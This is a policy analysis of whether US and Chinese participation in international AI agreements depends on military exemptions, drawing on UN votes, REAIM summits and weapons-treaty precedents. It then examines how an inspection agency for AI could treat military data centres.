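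Under Biden, the United States joined everything in the table, with or without a carve-out. Since then it has joined civilian texts somewhat more often than military ones. But if its eight refusals had been distributed at random among the 13 decisions, five or more would have been of military texts about 41 per cent of the time, so the difference is weak evidence. China's record seems closer to what the price-of-participation claim predicts. Three of its four refusals were of military texts, and a random distribution would produce three or more about 10 per cent of the time. That is suggestive at best, particularly because a government's decisions are not independent of one another.

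The totals suggest that the two governments' refusals follow different patterns, which may have different causes. Analysts often treat the refusals as a single phenomenon. For example, a July 2026 article in Just Security refers to "great powers' reluctance to engage in joint normative enterprises".

### Avoiding a rival's initiatives

If each government simply avoided its rival's initiatives, China would have refused American texts and the United States would have refused Chinese ones. The American declaration on military AI and China's organisation in Shanghai both fit this pattern.

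In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN resolution on civilian AI and supported the other's. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) quotes China's UN ambassador as saying that Beijing was "very appreciative of the positive role" the United States had played. Neither government had a blanket rule against its rival's drafts, at least when the subject was development and Biden was president.

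A third resolution with the same civilian scope did much worse. Russia introduced the draft in November 2026 in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Leaving out military AI did not secure the support of the United States, which complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia's sponsorship may not have been the only reason for the opposition. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its real discussions had begun, and Canada said its own objections were mainly procedural. China was not among the co-sponsors listed in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), and news reports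 do not give its vote.

China might also have refused to endorse texts on military AI because American allies sponsored them, but it has endorsed other AI texts from such allies. It endorsed Britain's declaration at Bletchley and the text of the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. South Korea and Spain hosted the second and third summits, whose texts China refused. When reporters asked about the second summit, in Seoul, China's Foreign Ministry pointed to Xi's own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Fox News.

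Avoidance of American initiatives cannot account for much of the gap between China's participation in military and civilian texts. Excluding every text that either government sponsored, alone or jointly, leaves four military texts, of which China joined two (50 per cent), and seven civilian ones, of which it joined six (86 per cent). The gap is almost as wide as when all texts are counted, where China joined 50 per cent of the military texts and 91 per cent of the civilian ones.

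### Preferring or distrusting the UN

China says it prefers to work through the UN, which the Trump administration distrusts. If the forum determined which agreements each government joined, China would join UN texts and refuse others, and the United States would have refused UN texts and joined others since 2025.

Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed China's main policy papers on AI from 2019 to 2024. They found three recurring themes: a preference for the UN, a larger role for developing countries, and respect for each country's own values and policies. They think the preference for the UN is probably meant to keep the United States from controlling global standards for AI safety. If they are right, China's choice of forum partly reflects its rivalry with Washington.

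The best evidence that the forum matters to China is its different responses to two texts with overlapping sponsors. RSIS points out that the Netherlands and South Korea, which created the REAIM summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. In November 2025 China voted for the disputed paragraphs of their UN resolution, but three months later it did not join Pathways to Action, the REAIM text from A Coruña. The forum was not the only difference, however. The UN resolution mainly arranged a meeting, whereas Pathways to Action listed actions for defence ministries to take.

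China has also acted against its stated preference for the UN. In a bilateral statement in Lima, it accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a year later it abstained on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. Among multilateral texts from outside the UN, China joined only one of the four that covered military AI but four of the five that left it out. Whether a text covers military AI therefore seems to matter to China even outside the UN.

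The forum explanation fits American speeches better than American conduct. The administration said it would welcome talks on military AI outside the UN, but it did not endorse the A Coruña text.

In its *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 military AI resolution, the United States also announced that it was joining the consensus on a UN resolution about cyber security. It recognised "the significance of the Global Mechanism", a permanent UN process on cyber security, but complained about possible costs and about references to gender in an earlier report. Armed forces use cyber operations as they use AI, so the administration can evidently tolerate a permanent UN process on a technology with military uses. But earlier administrations had taken part in the UN's cyber talks for years, and Washington may have found it easier to stay in than to leave them to Russia and China. The United States objects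 to UN work on AI because it could bring outside control over a technology in which the country leads, rather than because of a general dislike of the UN.

### The change of president

American refusals rose after January 2025 for both civilian and military texts, as they would if the change of administration were the main cause. The United States joined all 12 texts before then and five of 13 afterward, and the share it joined fell steeply in both groups.

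The military AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 allow the closest comparison because they had the same sponsors, forum and subject. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States voted for the first and against the second. Their contents differed by one procedural step. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) explains that the first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, and that the second called a three-day meeting to discuss the report. With so little else different, the change of president is the most likely reason the United States changed its vote.

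American votes on AI resolutions may partly reflect a position on UN resolutions in general, not only on military AI, because the United States has also opposed texts unrelated to AI. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which passed by 178 to 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Member states had adopted the text without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. On the day of the vote on Russia's AI draft, EconoTimes reports, the same committee approved a text on trade by 134 to 3, with the United States against, and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3. The United States said it could not support the text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

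The small-arms text passed by consensus in 2025, when Trump was already in office, and the United States opposed it a year later. Over the same period, the administration also hardened its position on the UN's scientific panel on AI, first joining the consensus and later forcing a vote. This suggests that the policy developed over time, so it is risky to treat the position of late 2026 as permanent.

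The change of president in Washington explains more of what the United States signed and refused than any other factor considered here, including whether an agreement had a carve-out. It does not explain why the Trump administration agreed to the New Delhi declaration, the incident channel or the understanding in Shenzhen. It also cannot explain why China refused the Blueprint, since Biden was still in office at the time.

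### Vague texts and specific ones

Perhaps governments accept texts on military AI until the texts become specific. The three REAIM summits help test this because the process stayed the same while the documents became more detailed. China endorsed only the first document, while the United States endorsed the first two but not the third.

That is roughly what the specificity explanation predicts for China, but it matters which details were new. RSIS identified three points in the Blueprint as important for developing norms on military AI: human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. The last two should have caused Beijing little difficulty, since its 2021 position paper had already asked states to obey humanitarian law and to restrict the military use of AI data. The nuclear passage was further from China's published position, although China accepted a narrower version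 two months later in Lima. So the obstacle may have been one provision rather than detail in general.

The comparison is weaker because the American declaration appeared between the first two summits and the Blueprint acknowledged it. A government that disliked the declaration might have refused the Blueprint for that reason alone.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is a clearer exception, because China did not endorse it even though it was general and set no rules for armed forces. Yet *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the company pledges made at the same summit. If Beijing had strongly objected to the summit's aims, it could probably have discouraged Zhipu from signing. Beijing may therefore have withheld its own endorsement for reasons that had little to do with the statement's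 content.

The specificity of a text does not explain what the United States signed and refused. It wrote one of the most detailed military texts in the table, and later voted against a resolution whose main practical effect was to convene a three-day meeting.

### Legal force and verification

A government that objects only to legal obligations would accept voluntary texts on military AI and refuse binding ones. The record offers no proper test of this prediction because the only two binding texts in the table, the Council of Europe convention and the agreement on the Shanghai organisation, both exclude military AI. No text in the table provides for inspectors.

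The best remaining defence of the claim that US and Chinese participation hinges on military carve-outs is that it could be true for treaties even if it is false for declarations. If so, the record since 2023 would look the same as it does now.

Neither government joins a text just because it is not legally binding. China has stayed out of three voluntary texts on military AI, and the United States has opposed or declined five since January 2025. However, a government may refuse a voluntary text because it sees the text as the first step towards a binding one. In explaining its 2025 vote on military AI, the United States warned that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime".

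*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a September 2026 declaration that called for mandatory tests of frontier AI systems before release and suggested an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. The United States, China and Britain did not sign. This account needs some caution because the same article wrongly states that the United States never signed the Council of Europe convention. Britain had endorsed Pathways to Action that February, so if the account is accurate, it was willing to join a voluntary text on military AI but not one on testing and oversight. At least for Britain, the difficulty may be rules for AI companies, which a military carve-out would leave in place.

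### Protecting a military advantage

Another possibility is that each government refuses to limit capabilities in which it leads or hopes to catch up. Much of the record fits this explanation. The United States endorsed practices it already followed, China proposed to ban weapons it has little reason to want, and in Lima both gave up an option that neither was known to be pursuing. Camp and Bachman suggest that China declined the American declaration because it was reluctant to limit its military options, though they add that Lima shows it may have red lines. An Associated Press report on the November 2026 weapons talks, published by Newsday, describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

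This explanation fits almost any refusal, because a country can be said to refuse whether it wants to stay ahead or catch up. To be useful, the explanation also has to predict who accepts, and when.

This explanation accounts poorly for when the United States changed its votes. The United States supported the UN resolutions and the Blueprint in 2024, then opposed the resolutions a year later. It was a leading developer of military AI in both years, and its military position changed much less than its votes did.

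A heavy stake in military AI evidently does not make a government refuse a voluntary text. The list of countries that endorsed Pathways to Action, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones; Turkey, a large exporter of them; and three of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The United States and China may be a special case, because each cares most about the other's restraint and neither had reason to expect it in A Coruña.

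The explanation fits China's choices better. All three military texts that China refused were more specific than the one it endorsed at a summit, and all three came from the United States or its allies, outside the UN. Explanations based on sponsorship, forum, specificity and military advantage therefore all predict the same refusals, as does the claim that participation depends on military carve-outs.

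The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command helps to distinguish objections to an agreement's content from objections to its forum or sponsor. It came from China's preferred forum, and the United States voted against it, so Beijing could not have seen it as an American initiative. China still abstained, which suggests that the content was the problem. This gives some support to the claim's premise that China sees certain limits on its armed forces as a disadvantage. But the resolution offered no civilian benefits in return, so the abstention does not show that China would give up a valuable civilian agreement to avoid similar limits.

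### How drafting shapes the record

All these comparisons use published texts, which sponsors usually revise beforehand with reluctant governments in mind. American diplomats removed the nuclear provisions from their own declaration before more than 50 countries joined it. At the CCW in November 2026, negotiators cut the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, and the United States and China then joined the consensus.

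When sponsors soften texts before publication, the two governments look more willing to accept military provisions than they are. Suppose sponsors have ten ideas for texts on military AI and China would refuse six as first written. If the sponsors soften five of those six enough for China to accept them, the record will contain nine acceptances and one refusal.

Sponsors of an agreement may leave out a military clause because they assume a great power would refuse it. If the power then signs, its signature looks like proof that the exemption was necessary, even though nobody asked whether it would accept the clause.

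Refusals are also less informative when the great powers take little part in the drafting. Horowitz and Kahn, in a piece published by the Council on Foreign Relations, advise against worrying about how far the two powers take part. If the organisers of the REAIM summits follow that advice, they will have less reason to fit their texts to either government. A refusal would then show only that Washington or Beijing disliked a document written with little regard for its views, and would be little evidence of what either might accept after real bargaining.

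The most serious gap in the evidence is that no sponsor has offered the two governments the same text with and without a military carve-out. In the two closest cases, the United States changed its position while the treatment of military AI stayed the same. The UN resolutions on military AI covered armed forces in both 2024 and 2025, but the United States changed its vote. The UN's scientific panel excluded military AI both when the United States let the General Assembly create it and when the United States voted against its members.

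## Whether the pattern would hold for a binding agency with inspectors

No AI agreement yet binds armed forces or provides for inspectors, so the closest evidence comes from weapons treaties. These bind their members' armed forces, and several provide for inspectors. The United States and China have joined some and refused others.

| Agreement | Armed forces | Inspections | United States | China |
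|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Covered | None | Joined | Joined |
| IAEA safeguards agreements | Weapons programmes left out | At civilian sites | In force 1980 | In force 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Covered | At declared sites, and elsewhere on challenge | Joined | Joined |
| CCW protocol on mines (1996) | Covered | None | Joined | Joined |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Covered | On request, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
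| Landmine ban (1997) | Covered | Fact-finding missions | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| Three-way nuclear talks (2020) | Covered | Left to the talks | Proposed them | Refused |

### Inspectors on military bases

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the case hardest to reconcile with the claim that American and Chinese participation depends on military carve-outs. It bans a whole class of weapon, does not exempt armed forces, and set up a permanent agency in The Hague with its own inspectors. The United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) record, and China did so the same day. Inspectors then spent years at American army depots watching staff destroy the stockpile, a task completed in July 2023.

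Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, including military bases. Only the agency's Executive Council can stop the visit, by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

Managed access rules let the host shield sensitive items while still showing that it complies. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present. It may also have inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Inspectors looking for nerve agent in a missile factory could therefore walk through the assembly hall while the guidance systems stayed covered. A host that closes off part of a site must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

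Both governments remained nervous about this. When China signed in 1993, it declared that members must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Congress went further, and under the U.S. Code the president may cite national security to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country. The president may also reject an individual inspector as a security risk, and no court may review that objection.

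The convention contains no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used the first of these powers would probably breach it. In effect, Congress wrote a national-security exception that the other members never accepted. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so it is unknown whether a president would use the power.

Congress enacted this exception in October 1998, 18 months after ratification. That timing does not fit well with the argument that the United States joined only because it could give itself the exception, which would support the claim that participation depends on carve-outs. However, some senators may have expected the exception when they voted.

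The low military value of the weapons is a better explanation. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, well before the convention existed. China declared no stockpile, and it benefited from the convention, which obliges Japan to clean up the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. An AI agency would ask both governments to limit something they want more of. In a brief on verification, the United Nations (2025) observed that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national-security priority.

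### The exemption in the IAEA model

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, supports the claim much better. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to the agency's inspectors. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, have no such duty.

The United States volunteered for inspections anyway. President Lyndon Johnson made the offer in 1967 to reassure allies such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980. A later Additional Protocol widened what the United States reports and where inspectors may go, but the State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, notes that the protocol contains the same national-security exclusion as the original agreement.

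The exclusion applies wherever inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places or information, according to the text reproduced by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The United States decides which activities qualify and may also use managed access near them. The U.S. Code bars giving the IAEA classified information. China's agreement is narrower still, since inspectors may visit only the civilian facilities that China designates.

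The United States and China both joined a binding inspection system that left out their weapons programmes, and it seems very unlikely that either would have let the IAEA count its warheads. This is the closest precedent for the claim that their participation in AI agreements depends on military carve-outs.

But the exclusion did the IAEA very little harm. NTI (2021), an American organisation that works on nuclear security, points out that the American protocol has a very different purpose from the model version on which it is based. Inspectors in Japan look for any diversion of material to a bomb, but they have nothing comparable to look for in the United States because the NPT lets the country keep its bombs. In 22 USC 8101, Congress described American acceptance as "completely voluntary" and as a way to demonstrate commitment to non-proliferation. An AI agency could copy this arrangement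 if its purpose were to stop other countries from building dangerous systems. If it were meant to restrain the United States and China, an exemption would remove much of what it was created to inspect.

### Weapons the two governments would not give up

The AI record has no case of a government naming its military conditions and then deciding whether to join based on the response. The landmine ban comes closest. In Oslo in September 1997, American negotiators asked for extra years to replace the mines defending South Korea, and for permission to keep the small mines that protect anti-tank mines from being cleared. The other governments refused, and President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

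These requests concerned particular weapons and would have left the American armed forces bound by the rest of the treaty. The United States and China also accepted the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and restricts where armies may lay them. China used its right to put off some of the technical requirements for up to nine years. The treaty and the protocol both bind armed forces and cover much the same weapons. As with the ban on blinding lasers, the two governments accepted the agreement that required them to give up less, in this case the protocol.

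The test ban is harder to interpret. Both governments signed the treaty in 1996, and both had declared a halt to explosive tests by then. In the negotiations, China wanted inspections to be difficult to launch, and it settled for a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve each one. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test to keep its arsenal reliable. China has never ratified it either, and the treaty cannot take effect unless both countries do. Each has thus been willing to stop testing on its own terms, but not to make the halt legally binding while the other remains free to test.

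China refused nuclear talks with the United States and Russia because of the difference in the size of their arsenals. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. At the time, China had a few hundred warheads and the United States had several thousand. In August 2025 the ministry again called three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic".

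The AI gap is much smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the American frontier. A common limit would therefore look less like a demand that the weaker side stay weak, although China may still prefer to catch up first.

A state may accept a ban but still object to inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and seismographs. The same paper describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The United States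 rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001 but stayed in the convention. A military exemption would not have addressed the companies' objection, and AI developers would have even more to protect.

These treaties suggest that the two governments accept binding limits on their forces when they place little value on the weapon, when the rival is bound too, and when they can protect unrelated secrets and have some say over who inspects what. The sample is small and mostly from the 1990s, when relations between the great powers were better. But under one of the treaties, the CWC, both governments accepted inspectors on military bases, which contradicts the strict version of the claim unless AI is a special case.

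### How agency designs treat military sites

The civilian-only body that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have no authority over military data centres. It would audit national regulators, who would deal with the companies, so that a state with leading developers could limit the spread of those developers' secrets. Trager and colleagues expect states to join because staying out would cut them off from members' markets. They also expect civilian rules to affect armies indirectly, since military systems depend on civilian technology and civilian inspections could test methods that armies might later accept.

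Because their definition of military AI depends on who directs the development, a government could remove a project from the agency's jurisdiction by putting its defence ministry in charge. The exemption would thus give governments a reason to move the most advanced work into the military.

The 2025 superintelligence treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs everywhere and require states to declare every cluster, including military ones, with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. MIRI says this would make the treaty more acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but worries that other members might consider it unfair.

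MIRI's draft would protect Washington and Beijing from challenge inspections more than the CWC does. Its Executive Council, which at first would consist of only those two governments, must agree on each inspection, so either government could block one at its own base by withholding consent. Under the CWC, it takes a large majority to stop a challenge inspection. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort against the other and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

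The present American administration would find remote off switches for chips especially hard to accept. MIRI lists them among its methods for monitoring chips, and they would let the Executive Council disable the hardware. NSPM-11's assurance clause is meant to prevent this kind of outside control. Washington would have a veto over any use of the switches, but its armed forces would still be running on hardware with an off switch that foreigners could access.

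As of mid-2025, MIRI judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. It attributes their reluctance to how leaders see the danger, and expects this to change if leaders come to share its view. MIRI does not propose a military exemption to overcome that reluctance.

Research on verification gives a reason not to exempt military sites from inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the owner claims, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part, so the whole system is only as good as that part. An exempt data centre would be the obvious place to cheat, because nobody would check its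 work even though its location was known.

Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military applications. The software that steers a drone towards a tank could fall well below that threshold. An agency with this scope could inspect large military data centres while leaving most weapons software alone, so covering military AI would restrict armed forces less than it might seem.

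How to inspect without exposing secrets is the main technical problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on whether states can verify it. Baker and colleagues describe six partly independent methods:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that read the traffic between chips;
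- sensors that measure properties such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The first three need more research and testing, and a determined state could probably still get around them. The last three are available now, but their effectiveness depends on people talking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart would instead keep AI data centres off sensitive military installations, because inspectors there might see things unrelated to AI.

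### Where a prohibited training run could go

Suppose a state has three large data centres. Companies own A and B, and the army owns C. Each holds 100,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 150 megawatts according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The state has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations but secretly wants to carry one out. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, a single site would need just under four months to reach that limit.

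| Rule for military sites | What inspectors see at C | Easiest place for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing, perhaps not even its existence | C, or any new military site |
| Exemption of listed sites | Its location and size, from outside | C |
| Managed access | Power use, cabling and a sample of racks, but no data | A shielded part of C, or a hidden site |
| Full coverage | The same as at A and B, including code and data | A hidden site |

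Under full exemption, the state can copy the model and the code from A to C and continue there without moving any chips. If C is too small, the army can build a fourth site or take over B. Inspectors at A and B would accurately report that everything there was in order. Something similar happened in Iraq, where, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, annual IAEA inspections of declared sites almost entirely missed a large covert weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War.

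Exempting only listed sites is better because it limits the danger. A rival that knows C holds 100,000 chips can estimate that C could complete about three prohibited runs a year. It can check overhead images for new cooling equipment and, if the agreement tracks chips from the factory, count deliveries. But it still can't tell whether C is training a banned model or running an old one to plan supply routes. Satellite counts of missile silos in the 1970s didn't have this problem, because a silo has only one use. The limit also disappears if the state can add sites to the list whenever it likes.

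Under managed access, inspectors would enter data center C while the army covered its screens and withheld its data. They might fit sealed power meters and check the cables between racks. Training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would suggest that C was not being used for training, even if the inspectors never learned what the model was for.

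The lower the agreement sets its limit on the number of operations in a run, the less the army can safely keep from inspectors, and a very low limit leaves almost no room for military secrecy. If the army kept inspectors away from 5 per cent of the racks, the 5,000 chips in them would need more than six years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but only 56 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

By the same arithmetic, a possible compromise would exempt small military sites but not large ones. A base with 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. The agreement would have to count all exempt bases together, since an army could link them, and tighten the cap over time. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, three years of progress would reduce 32 years of computation to a little over one.

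If an agreement covered every data centre, a state could evade inspection only by using a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites and other methods would find most undisguised data centres of 10,000 H100s or more. But if a state tried to hide them, nobody could rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues consider a site underground or disguised as ordinary industry more likely than one on the seabed, where equipment would be hard to repair.

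So cheating would still be possible even under full coverage. But whoever runs a hidden site must conceal its chips, power supply and workers, and finding the site would prove a violation. Neither is true of an exempt site. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that they assess only technical limits, and that legal and sovereignty problems may stop inspectors sooner. A locked gate at C is one such problem.

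### What an exemption does to the bargain

A military exemption makes joining an agreement more attractive to a government by sparing its own military programme. But it also spares its rival's, which is probably the one it fears most, and that can make joining less attractive. The claim that participation depends on military exemptions accounts only for the first effect. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage.

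A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could outweigh the attraction. Suppose a government values its rival's compliance at 10 and would lose 20 if the rival secretly cheated. Exposing its own secrets to inspectors would also harm it.

| Rule for military sites | Chance that the rival cheats unseen | Value of the rival's promise | Cost of exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
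| Full exemption | 40% | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Managed access | 15% | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Full coverage | 10% | 7 | 5 | 2 |

With these figures, the government refuses the agreement with the exemption and joins either of the others. The exemption keeps all its secrets from exposure but gives the rival's promise a negative value. Managed access has the highest value because it gives up only a little assurance and protects most of the secrets, but this depends on the inspection tools working. If they were so poor that the chance of undetected cheating rose to 30 per cent, managed access would be worth −1 and the government would refuse it too.

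The result also depends on what the agreement is for. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme offers safer products and access to markets, benefits that barely depend on what a rival's army is training. If every row in the table started from a value of 10, full exemption would score highest, with 10 compared to 8 and 5 for the others. An exemption therefore does little harm to an agency that sets standards for companies, but it would defeat the purpose of one meant to stop a race between two governments.

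Defenders of exemptions can fairly reply that an agency with a gap may be better than none. The two governments would keep spying on each other's exempt sites, and inspectors would gain experience at civilian ones. This argument is weaker for an agreement to halt dangerous training, because each side would be holding back its companies while unsure what the other's military was doing. A side that thought it was falling behind would have good reason to leave.

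The United States faced this choice over chemical weapons. In 1984 it proposed a treaty that would let inspectors into any government or military site at 24 hours' notice, because it wanted to see inside Soviet bases. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections without a right of refusal. American officials then had to think harder about letting foreign inspectors into their own most secret facilities, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. The negotiators settled on managed access rather than an exemption for military sites, and both the United States and China joined the treaty.
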